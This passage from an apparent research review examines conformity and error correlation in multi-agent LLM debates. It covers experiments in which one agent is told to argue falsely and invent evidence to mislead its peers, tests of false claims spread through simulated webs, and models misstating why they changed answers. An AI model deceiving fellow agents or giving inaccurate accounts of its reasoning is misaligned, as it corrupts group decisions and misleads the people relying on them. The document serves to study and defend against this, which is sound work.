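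Ko and colleagues also lengthened a single adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the honest peers still wrote one sentence each. The larger Qwen model lost about 10 points on stereotype questions that contained the answer, and almost nothing on those that did not. A longer message also contains more claims, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. It does suggest that a single adversary can do damage with a long message that it does not do with a short one, which matters if agents given false sources write longer messages than peers answering from memory.

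### Debates without an adversary

Every group so far contained at least one agent that was trying to deceive the others. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups in which all the agents were trying to answer correctly. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared the majority vote before the agents read each other's responses with the vote after two rounds of debate.

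Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. It lowered accuracy in seven groups on exam questions from many subjects and in four on school mathematics. Many of the drops were small, and the thirty results are not independent because the groups shared models and questions. But some drops were large. On the exam questions, a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, below the 34.0% that Mistral, the weaker model, scored alone.

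Debate did better on mathematics, as we would expect if agents can check each other's working. One Llama and two Mistral agents rose from 61.0% to 64.8%, though two Llamas and one Mistral fell from 82.6% to 75.8%. The results also bear on the gains that Du and colleagues found on exam questions, where they had reported no vote for comparison. In the new experiment, debate changed very little for GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. Three copies scored 82.6% individually, 81.4% by voting and 82.2% after debate.

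Wynn and colleagues traced the losses to agents changing right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling each agent that it would earn a payoff only for correct answers. The instruction did not significantly reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them. This fits the explanation that the agents misjudged how strong their peers' answers were as evidence, since an agent that knowingly gave up accuracy to agree with its peers should have responded to the payoff. But a model may simply fail to act on an instruction about a payoff it never receives.

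A more accurate model isn't necessarily more persuasive to its peers. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. Grok-4.20 was among the less accurate models and revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet its reasoning accounted for 324 of Qwen-VL's changes of verdict. A stubborn agent can have the same effect as an adversary without intending any harm.

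### One deceptive adviser

A Mixture of Agents passes drafts through layers of models instead of holding a debate. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tests a version in which three models each answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the results. The paper uses AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests. A judging model compares each response with one from an earlier GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons the system wins, adjusted for length.

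Llama-3.1-70B won 38.1% of comparisons on its own and 49.2% as the aggregator of an honest group. Wolf and colleagues then told one of the three models in the second layer, the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, to argue for the opposite of what the other models had written and to make up evidence if necessary. The score fell to 37.9%, so one deceptive agent out of seven eliminated the group's benefit. When the deceiver was a smaller model, Mixtral-8x22B, the score was 43.8%, still well above the aggregator's solo score, and it took two deceivers in that layer to lower it to 38.1%.

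On a reading test, Wolf and colleagues split a passage among the agents and hid it from the aggregator, Mixtral-8x22B. The aggregator scored 37.9% with no help and 92.8% with honest advisers. When one agent argued against the right answer, accuracy fell to 44.3%. The aggregator could not check the passage, so the test measures how much it relied on advice when it had nothing else. Removing the deceptive agent raised accuracy by 45 points, even though this also removed that agent's share of the passage.

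The damage was also largely reversible. Wolf and colleagues converted the second layer's responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, sorted them into two clusters, and discarded the smaller cluster before passing the rest to the aggregator. This brought the AlpacaEval score back to 50.2% and the reading score to 82%. However, the filter works because the deceiver is outnumbered, so it would also discard the response of a lone agent that was right when the others were wrong, even though discussion is supposed to help such an agent.

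### A fair comparison with one model

These experiments establish that a model can abandon a correct answer because of what its peers write, but not that a group is easier to mislead than one model. The rise from 0.6% to 44.8% is the difference between groups without an attacker and groups with one. Amayuelas and colleagues also compare attacked debates with honest ones, while Ko and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues use as their baseline a single model that hasn't read the falsehood. That single model might do just as badly or worse if it were given the same false message. In the Mixture of Agents result, a group with a deceptive agent performs as well as a single model with no deceptive agent.

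Huang and colleagues report one direct comparison, in which a lone honest agent faced the same attacker as the group. The group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. This weakens the claim that honest peers offer much protection, though it doesn't support the view that they make a model easier to mislead on average.

Wynn and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they planted no falsehood, so the single model and the group started with the same information. The cleanest comparison comes from their groups made of copies of one model. After debate, three Llama agents scored higher than one on all three question sets, and three GPT-4o-mini agents scored about the same as one. Only Mistral did clearly worse in a group, scoring 24.4% on exam questions compared with 34.0% alone, though it gained 12 points on mathematics. These are small, older models, so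 the results may not carry over to current ones.

Defenders of this view can still reply that giving the single model the same false message leaves out part of the danger, because a group has more ways for a falsehood to get in. Suppose each agent has an independent 5% chance of reading a false source and believes any false source it reads. A lone model is then misled 5% of the time. In a group of ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one agent reads such a source. If that agent persuaded others as effectively as the single attacker in *Believed but Not Said*, an average member of the group would be misled about 21% of the time.

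This calculation depends on some generous assumptions. A misinformed agent is usually less insistent than an attacker, and agents that share a search tool may all read the same false page, in which case adding agents doesn't make the group more likely to encounter it. The calculation also uses the average across individual agents, which can differ from the group's error rate. With one attacker and nine honest agents, 44.8% means that about four honest agents are misled per conversation on average. If exactly four were misled every time, they and the attacker would tie with the other five in a vote. If instead all nine were misled on some questions and none on the rest, the vote would be wrong on a little under half the questions. The system's reliability can therefore vary widely at the same average, depending on whether the agents fail together and how the system counts their answers.

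## Whether a peer's message misleads more than other false text

A language model receives a peer's message as text in its prompt, just as it receives a web page from a search tool or a remark from a user. A false claim might therefore be equally persuasive whatever its apparent source. A group would then mislead its members only by exposing them to more false text, and a single model that read the same text would go wrong just as often. But if models give a claim extra weight because it comes from a peer, discussion carries a risk that reading documents does not.

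### Learned knowledge and text in the prompt

A knowledge conflict is usually a clash between what a model learned in training and the text in its prompt. No simple rule resolves these conflicts. What a model learned may be wrong or out of date, which is one reason developers give models search tools, and those tools would be useless if the model always relied on its training. But a model that always relied on its prompt would accept any claim on a web page. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) divides earlier research into conflicts with retrieved evidence and conflicts with what a user supplies, and treats claims from other agents as a further case.

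*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how far false text can mislead a model that has no peers. The test put 1,000 questions from CounterFact to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One question was which sport Kenny Lofton played professionally. The correct answer is baseball, and the false answer was football.

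Vicuna gave the false answer 1.5% of the time when the prompt contained nothing false, 47.7% when the prompt stated the false answer without evidence, and 95.3% when it also included evidence invented by GPT-4. With evidence invented by Vicuna, the rate was 87.1%. Gemma already gave the false answer 96.0% of the time when the prompt only stated it, and evidence raised this to 99.9%. For LLaMA 3, evidence raised the rate from 75.7% to 96.1%. In another set of questions, where the false answers were deliberately harmful or biased, GPT-4's evidence lowered LLaMA 3's rate from 66.0% to 60.7%.

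These small models answered only about a third to a half of the CounterFact questions correctly even without a false claim, so they often had no correct knowledge for the prompt to contradict. When LLaMA 3 read the bare claim, 37.8% of its responses counted as right and 75.7% as false. These add up to more than 100%, so some responses must have counted as both, and the figures overstate how often a model dropped the true answer entirely.

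*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares documents with conversation. The researchers wrote 540 claims about things that don't exist, such as a seventh member of the pop group IVE. One agent promoted each claim to five honest agents over ten rounds, by sending them messages and by publishing articles on a simulated web that the honest agents could search. Qwen3-8B accepted 4.1% of the claims when asked about them directly. Honest agents running on this model accepted 27.5% by the last round if they could only talk, 85.0% if they could only search, and 88.2% if they could do both.

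Documents thus misled agents far more than peers did, but the articles and messages were worded differently, and the conversation contained more disagreement. An honest agent that rejected the claim could tell its peers so, but it published an article only if it accepted the claim. The original web pages didn't mention the invented thing, so a search turned up support and no denials. When Yu and colleagues let honest agents publish articles whatever their view, acceptance fell only from 84.4% to 80.4%. However, most agents still accepted the claims, so there may have been few denials to find.

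Models do not always accept what a false document says. In the debates that Becker and colleagues ran, agents given a false passage often did not give its answer. A model also accepts a claim about an unknown product more easily than one that contradicts a fact it knows, because it can't remember that the product does not exist. Yu and colleagues graded their claims by plausibility. Four Qwen models accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims, but still accepted 82.4% of the impossible ones, such as those that contradicted a mathematical definition. Some stronger models accepted fewer claims. With all channels open, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 35.1% of the whole set and GPT-5.5 accepted 50.4%.

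### The same answer from a different source

When the source of a message changes, its text usually changes too, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. Yu and colleagues found that honest agents running Claude Opus 5 accepted 47.2% of the claims tested when the fabricator was also Opus 5, but 10.0% of a sample of 100 when it was Qwen3-8B. The smaller model may have written less convincing text, or Opus 5 may have found text like its own more persuasive. The second explanation can't fully account for the results, since Llama-3.1-8B accepted more claims when the fabricator was Qwen3-8B (81.2%) than when it was another copy of Llama (64.7%).

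To isolate the effect of the source, researchers have to keep the false answer the same and change only its label. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) did this in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, using 12 open-weight models and nine sets of questions. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer, and the researchers counted how often it switched from its own answer to theirs. In one version, the prompt told the model that it belonged to Group Blue and labelled every peer as Blue or every peer as Green. Other versions labelled the peers as AI assistants or humans, or as members of the model's own family or GPT models. Without labels, the models switched 13.3% of the time.

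| Labels on the peers | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistant or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Within each row, the peers' answers are identical and only their labels differ, so the source affected conformity. The colours are the strongest evidence of this, because being in Group Green has no bearing on whether an answer is right. But the labels mostly made models discount outsiders. Compared with unlabelled peers, sharing a colour raised conformity by about 3 points, and having a different colour lowered it by about 9.

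Most of this effect disappeared when Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before answering. Conformity was then 6.7% with unlabelled peers, 8.1% with peers from the model's own group and 5.6% with outsiders, averaged over the three kinds of label. Models that reason at length may therefore be less sensitive to who is speaking. The experiment shows that some peers are more persuasive than others, but it can't show whether peers are more persuasive than documents, because the wrong answer never came from a document.

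Bito and colleagues also kept the peers' opinions fixed in their vote on which fruit to display. Attaching names to the votes changed what was at stake in disagreeing, but not the source of the opinions. In a separate test that changed the description of the peers, five of the six models conformed more when told that the peers had seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting. This is a reason to take the peers' advice, so following it need not be a response to social pressure.

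The models also saw records of earlier meetings in which others had endorsed a particular speaker. Four of the six models then agreed with that speaker more often. For three models, some of this influence carried over to a stranger who wore the same colour of shirt, but one model showed the opposite pattern and two never followed the stranger. These results show that irrelevant social details can sway an arbitrary choice. However, the choice didn't depend on anything the models had learned in training, and they might be harder to sway on a fact they know.

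Bito and colleagues also measured how Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity shifted when the ballot was named and how it shifted when the peers were well informed. The two shifts pointed in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers and quickly became more alike in the last five. This may mean that the model handles social pressure and information differently. But any two sentences with different meanings should affect the early layers differently, so a convincing test would also need sentences unrelated to conformity.

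### What a model has seen its peers do before

A model may also judge its peers by their past answers. Weng and colleagues tested this with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning. Six peers answered each question before the model did. In the simplest misleading version, they all gave a wrong answer. In the "trust" version, they answered correctly in several earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer. The "doubt" version reversed this, with wrong answers in the earlier rounds and then the right one. The researchers counted how often a model gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly alone.

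This happened 23.5% of the time with no history, 31.3% in the trust version and 47.2% in the doubt version, averaged over the largest model from each of five families. The doubt result is surprising because the peers' final answer matched the one the model would have given by itself, so a model that merely copied the latest answer in its prompt would have stayed right.

These results may not mean that the models learned which peers to trust, because Weng and colleagues changed much of the prompt. The versions with a history contain several more questions and answers, and in the doubt version, the earlier peer answers were wrong. Seeing so many wrong answers might lower a model's accuracy regardless of who gave them. A good record also did not always make the peers more misleading. It raised the rate of harmful flips from 14.7% to 44.4% for the largest Llama 3 model but lowered it from 39.7%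 to 28.4% for Gemma 2.

The models' own explanations for changing their answers are a poor guide to the cause. In every case examined, the model's answer had moved with the peers or the history, yet when asked why, Llama 3 acknowledged its peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260.

KAIROS, a test in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), keeps the length of the history constant and varies how often the peers agreed with the model in earlier rounds, from never to always. Song and colleagues call this agreement "trust", regardless of whether the peers were right. In the current round, a peer could contradict a right answer with the wrong option that the model considered either most or least plausible.

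Qwen2.5-14B kept fewer of its right answers when the peers had always agreed with it before than when they never had. The share fell from 67.5% to 54.0% when the peers gave the most plausible wrong option, and from 73.6% to 51.2% when they gave the least plausible one. The model also accepted corrections somewhat more often, switching from a wrong answer to the peers' right one 72.5% of the time if they had always agreed with it before and 67.1% if they never had. Each question was tested at only one level of past agreement, so these figures compare different questions, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

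Song and colleagues changed only the source's record, keeping its label and the rule for choosing its current answer the same. Their result shows that familiarity can make a peer more persuasive, but the reason might not be social. If a model is usually right, a source that agrees with it is probably reliable too, and a reader could reasonably judge a news site the same way. To test whether the effect is social, the experiment would need a version in which documents had the same record.

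### Repetition, agreement and replies

A group can increase the influence of a false claim even if its members put no special trust in each other, because they can repeat the claim, appear to agree on it, and answer objections to it.

A false claim repeated across search results can have the same effect on a model as one repeated by peers in a conversation. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B ten search results, with no discussion involved, and varied how many supported the false claim. The model accepted 88.1% of the claims when one result supported them and at least 98.0% when five or more did. Because acceptance was already so high with one result, repetition could add little.

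The effect of apparent agreement is harder to isolate. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a small Llama 3 model became less accurate when its peers all gave the same wrong answer, while peers who disagreed with one another had little effect. The mere presence of other speakers therefore did not cause the drop. But when peers disagree, each wrong answer also appears less often, so the result could reflect either agreement or repetition. *Not Just RLHF* provides more specific evidence, because its panel misled a model more than a user did only when a closing statement noted the peers' agreement.

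*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten peers were often no more persuasive than five, and in many cases were less persuasive. The content of the peers' answer mattered much more than their number. Models readily conformed to an answer close to what they would have said themselves, but hardly at all to one that was far from it.

A peer who breaks from a wrong majority and gives the right answer doesn't reliably reduce conformity. In Asch's experiments on people, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found no such benefit when the ally belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally did not, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. Weng and colleagues found that Qwen2-72B abandoned its own right answer about 30% of the time with six previously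 reliable peers, and 39.9% of the time when one of them was replaced by a peer with a poor record who now gave the right answer. In both cases, a right answer from a distrusted source appears to have made the wrong answer more attractive.

Following a unanimous group is not always a mistake. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, a model is 80% sure of one, and five peers all give the other. Each peer is right 70% of the time. If the peers reached their answers independently, their agreement favours their answer by

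(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

Suppose a model gives its own answer odds of 4 to 1, and five peers all choose the only other possible answer. If each peer is right 70% of the time and answered independently, their agreement favours that answer by about 69 to 1, so the model should switch. But if all five copied the answer from one source that is right 70% of the time, their agreement favours it by only 2.3 to 1, and the model should keep its own. Whether conforming is reasonable therefore depends on where the peers got their answers, which a model often cannot tell from their messages.

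Unlike a fixed document, a live opponent can also answer objections. The peers in the tests by Weng, Song, Soffer and Bito and their colleagues never did this, because the researchers had fixed the peers' answers in advance. The attackers in *Believed but Not Said* did answer objections, but for most of the models, much of the damage came in the first round, when the attackers had had little opportunity to reply. The fabricator in the experiment by Yu and colleagues had ten rounds to argue, yet conversation alone persuaded Qwen3-8B much less often than search results did. These results suggest that tailored replies are not the main source of harm, although they could still matter for models that resist at first.

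### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate these causes, researchers could start with questions that a model reliably answers correctly alone. For each question, they would write a false passage with some invented evidence and always put it at the same place in the prompt. Only a short introduction would change, attributing the passage to a document, the user or another agent. They would also write four more versions of each passage that make the same claim in different words. Each of the following comparisons would then isolate one factor.

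| Conditions to compare | What differs |
|---|---|
| One peer and one document, with the same passage | Whether the source is a peer |
| One peer and the user, with the same passage | Whether the speaker is a peer or the user |
| One peer posting five versions and one peer posting a single version | How often the claim appears |
| Five peers posting one version each and one peer posting all five | How many agents appear to agree |
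| Five peers and five documents, with the same five versions | Whether the agreeing sources are peers |
| A peer answering the model's objections and a peer posting replies written for another conversation | Whether the replies address the objections |

The passages should be only moderately convincing. If a single document already misled the model nine times out of ten, a peer's message could hardly mislead it more often. The researchers should also test several models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, since models that know the same facts can differ greatly in how well they resist false text. They should repeat the comparisons with true passages on questions the model gets wrong, because a label that made a model equally receptive to true and false passages would call for a different remedy from one that mainly made false passages more convincing.

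Suppose one peer misled the model no more often than one document did, but five peers misled it more often than one peer who posted all five versions. The harm would then come from apparent agreement, and researchers could next tell the model that all five peers had read the same page. Their agreement should then count for little more than a single report. If the model were still misled as often, it would be counting the peers without regard to how they came to agree.

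## Whether agents' errors stay independent once they talk

Agreement among five agents is strong evidence for an answer only if each reached it independently. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may make the same mistakes even before they communicate. Reading each other's answers could then make their mistakes more alike.

### Why crowds can be wise

The average of many guesses is often more accurate than most of the guesses, because those that are too high cancel those that are too low. For numerical estimates, the relation is exact:

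(error of the average)² = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

The variance measures how widely the estimates spread around their own average. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they say 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100. The members' squared errors average 1,500 and the variance is 1,400, so most of the individual error cancels out when the estimates are averaged. They then see each other's estimates and revise them to 105, 108 and 117. The members are now closer to the truth on the whole, with an average squared error of 126, but the variance has fallen to 26 and the crowd's average is still 110. All three estimates are now too high, so the truth lies outside their range.

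Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in one year. Each student estimated every figure five times and earned more for accurate estimates. Between rounds, some saw nobody else's estimates, some saw the average of their group of 12, and some saw all the group's estimates. Seeing other people's estimates made the students more confident and narrowed the spread of their estimates, but it did not make the group's combined estimate more accurate, and the true figure ended up nearer the edge of their range.

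Influence can also make a group more accurate. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola had groups of 40 people estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. People answered once alone, then revised twice after seeing the average estimate of their contacts. In decentralised networks, where everyone had four contacts, the group's average became more accurate even though the estimates grew more alike. People with better first estimates revised them less, which pulled the others towards the truth. In centralised networks, where everyone could see one central person's estimate, the average moved towards that estimate, whether or not this made it more accurate.

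Influence thus helps a crowd when its more accurate members are also harder to sway, which may not be true of language models. In the crop-disease debates above, one of the less accurate models hardly ever changed its verdict. A judge or last speaker can also hold the kind of central position that did damage in the human networks.

### How many independent opinions a group holds

A formula from survey statistics converts a group of similar judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average of n judges is then as precise as the average of

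n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. A hundred would be worth only 3.26, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, here 3.33. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of language models that judge other models' work, assuming that all pairs of judges are equally correlated.

Copies of one model are often much more correlated than that. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times each. The correlation between a model's repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The correlation did not appear to be related to a model's size or family, or to whether it reasoned before answering.

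In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, using a setting that removes most of the randomness from the model's answers. All five copies gave the same answer to nearly 80% of the questions. A single copy was right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right 76.2% of the time. If the copies had made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 90% of the time.

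Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

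This rate of agreement differs from the ρ in the formula because it leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract any reader, and if the answer key contains a mistake, every good model that gives the true answer will appear to share an error, which could account for part of the similarity among accurate models. Unlike mistakes in the key, tempting options are a problem for a developer who wants votes that correct each other, whatever makes those options tempting.

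More recent estimates use the formula directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families supplied only about two independent votes on whether one sentence follows from another. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models supplied about 1.6, based on a correlation of 0.52 between their votes. But that correlation includes correct votes, and models that correctly recognize the same packages will vote alike, so it overstates how much their errors coincide.

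The small benefit of voting also suggests that models' errors are not independent. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small models on deciding whether a student's solution was correct. The best model scored nearly 90%. Juries of three models chosen from the top five gained only 0.06 points from voting, whereas three independent judges with 89% accuracy would have reached about 97%.

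Lowering the correlation between agents' answers doesn't guarantee a better vote, either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) mixed a small Llama model with a small Qwen model in an exploratory test in *PACE*, which presents a method for evaluating multi-agent systems. The correlation between the agents' correctness fell by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

### How reading makes errors more alike

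Discussion can remove even the differences a mixed group starts with. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, gave agents 11 optimization problems whose solutions a program could score. Such problems leave more room for variety than factual questions do, and models from different families found structurally different solutions when they worked alone. Once they read each other's complete solutions, their proposals converged within one round, mainly because agents stayed close to the first solution they saw.

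Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 exam questions for three rounds each. All five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Overall, though, the debates were about as accurate as voting among independent samples. As in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, interaction mainly affected agreement. A developer who trusted unanimous answers would therefore accept far more wrong answers from the debates than from independent samples.

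Copying alone can produce this result. If agents sometimes adopt the answer of a randomly chosen peer, right and wrong answers spread equally easily, so average accuracy stays the same, but more and more answers trace back to the same original. Suppose that in each round, any two agents whose answers still have separate origins have a 30% chance of coming to share one. The correlation between two agents is then 0.3 after one round, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. Ten initially independent agents become equivalent to 2.7, 1.8 and 1.4 independent ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that a majority vote under this kind of imitation eventually becomes no more accurate than a single agent.

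### When flips lower average accuracy

Discussion can also change how accurate the agents are. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round, a the probability that a wrong agent becomes right, and b the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. After the round, the expected share that are right is

p + (1 − p)a − pb

The gain comes only from agents that were wrong and the loss only from agents that were right, so an accurate group has little to gain and much to lose. Accuracy falls whenever p is above

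a / (a + b)

Suppose that in each round a wrong answer is corrected with probability a = 0.3 and a correct answer becomes wrong with probability b = 0.1. The threshold is then 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. A group that starts at 85% accuracy gains 4.5 percentage points from corrections (0.15 × 0.3) and loses 8.5 from correct answers that become wrong (0.85 × 0.1), so it falls to 81%. A second round takes it to 78.6%, and further rounds bring it closer to 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% in the first round and approaches 75% from below.

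This model comes from *PACE*, where Sajjadi Mohammadabadi assumes that a and b stay constant and do not depend on how many peers are right. The model describes the average agent, so the group's vote may behave differently.

Answers can also change without any persuasion. If agents ignored the discussion and answered again with the same accuracy p, a would equal p and b would equal 1 − p. At 70% accuracy, 70% of the wrong agents would become right and 30% of the right ones would become wrong, but overall accuracy would not change. To measure the peers' effect, we need to know how often agents change their answers when asked again alone.

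### What the measured flips look like

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons, and asked the models to reconsider. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The table shows how often models changed their answers in this condition and the threshold that follows from the formula.

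| Model | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.6% | 4.1% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 17.8% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.4% | 51.7% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2% | 10.5% | 23% |
| All four | 32.7% | 15.6% | 68% |

The models differ so much that the same discussion could help one and harm another. Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" lowered the combined threshold from 68% to 60%. The peers' answers don't explain every change in the models' answers. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, Mistral and Llama changed about 44% of their answers, compared with less than 10% for Qwen and Gemma.

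Harmful flips rose from 15.6% to 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong, and corrective flips rose from 32.7% to 51.5% when they were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, though they note that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder and that the peers offered no reasons that might have helped. The comparison is also uneven because the right answer already had three votes in the mixed condition and no wrong answer had more than one, so a unanimous wrong group was a bigger change from that baseline than a unanimous right one. Qwen followed unanimous peers almost equally often whether they were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%).

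Hao and colleagues used real answers from the five copies of GPT-4o. On the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed and a second round was recorded, each agent answered again under three separate conditions. It saw its own earlier answer alone, with its peers' answers, or with its peers' answers and reasoning. The first condition is a control that raw flip counts lack, and in it agents changed 37% of their answers.

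Among agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 1,466 were right and 1,811 were wrong. After seeing the other agents' answers, 295 of the right agents (20.1%) switched to a peer's wrong answer, and 349 of the wrong agents (19.3%) switched to the right one. At these rates, switching lowers accuracy only if more than 49% of agents start out right. Here 45% did, so peers had a small positive effect. We can't compare the 49% threshold with GPT-4o's 75% accuracy on all 4,900 questions, because most of those questions produced no disagreement.

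The rates varied widely with how many of an agent's four peers shared its answer, as the next table shows. The correction figures include only wrong agents with at least one right peer, since the others had no right answer to adopt.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right to wrong, answers only | Wrong to right, answers only | Right to wrong, with reasons | Wrong to right, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
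| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

The bottom row is the best evidence that correct answers have an advantage. A single dissenting peer that gave only its answer changed the agent's mind three times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. But in the top row, agents that were right and had no support abandoned their answers 68.4% of the time, and 95.9% of the time when they also read their peers' reasoning. If discussion protected correct minorities, reading the reasoning should have lowered this rate.

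We can use these rates to estimate how one round changes a divided group. If four agents are right and one is wrong, reading each other's reasons produces about 0.76 corrections and 0.26 harmful flips on average, a net gain of 0.50 right agents. If one is right and four are wrong, it produces about 0.59 corrections and 0.96 harmful flips, a net loss of 0.37. Discussion with reasons therefore tends to strengthen whichever side is in the majority. When agents saw only answers, both groups gained right agents, about 0.35 in the first and 0.07 in the second. These estimates are rough because the top row combines groups whose peers were divided in different ways.

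In the simple model, where rates are constant, every group drifts towards the same intermediate level of accuracy. If agents follow the majority instead, groups that start mostly right tend to improve and groups that start mostly wrong tend to get worse, as with voting. The threshold is therefore best used to describe one round on a particular set of questions. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, showing agents their peers' reasoning, compared with letting them reconsider alone, corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, so accuracy stayed at 77.35%.

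In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), three agents tried to work out which characters in a logic puzzle always lie, always tell the truth, or may do either. They discussed one character at a time and could revise their view after each discussion. Agents that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, while those that began in a wrong majority ended up right only 3.6% to 34.4% of the time. Stronger models generally recovered more often.

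In Wu and colleagues' debates, the average agent's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. Agents that start with such low accuracy have many errors to correct. They also rechecked each character during the debate, and Wu and colleagues did not test how much they would have improved by rechecking on their own. The group's accuracy rose even more on the easier puzzles, from 17.3% to 69.3%, but there a stronger model such as GPT-5 could break ties.

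*SLMJURY* tested debate at high starting accuracy, with the best judges already right nearly 90% of the time. Laddha and colleagues had three judges give separate verdicts, then criticise and refine them for up to five rounds. Some groups combined different models and others used copies of one. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration. At a starting accuracy of 89%, wrong judges would have to be about eight times as likely to switch to the right answer as right judges to switch to a wrong one for accuracy to stay the same. The fall at high starting accuracy and the rise at low starting accuracy both fit the threshold model, but they do not confirm it because the tasks also differed. A better test would vary the starting accuracy while keeping the model and type of question the same.

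### Whether corrections can be made to dominate

Let p be the agents' average accuracy before discussion, a the rate at which wrong agents switch to the right answer, and b the rate at which right agents switch to a wrong one. Discussion raises average accuracy only if a / b exceeds p / (1 − p), which is 1.5 for agents that start at 60% and 9 for agents that start at 90%. Making agents more open to their peers, or more stubborn, is not enough if it changes a and b in proportion, because the ratio stays the same.

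Prompts have not reliably kept agents' errors independent. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, step-by-step reasoning reduced changes from right answers to wrong ones only when the peers were unanimously wrong, and an extra instruction to reflect made models less willing to change any answer. Hao and colleagues gave agents a prompt encouraging independence in the one-fifth of cases where an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. In those cases, changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points and changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

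The same approach worked much better when the researchers used the answer key. They selected agents that had answered correctly and had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, then gave the prompt to the 20% of them most at risk of being misled. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points. A real system has no answer key, and the available clues are weak. From the first round, Hao and colleagues could predict fairly well which agents would adopt a peer's answer, but much less well which of those would change from right to wrong.

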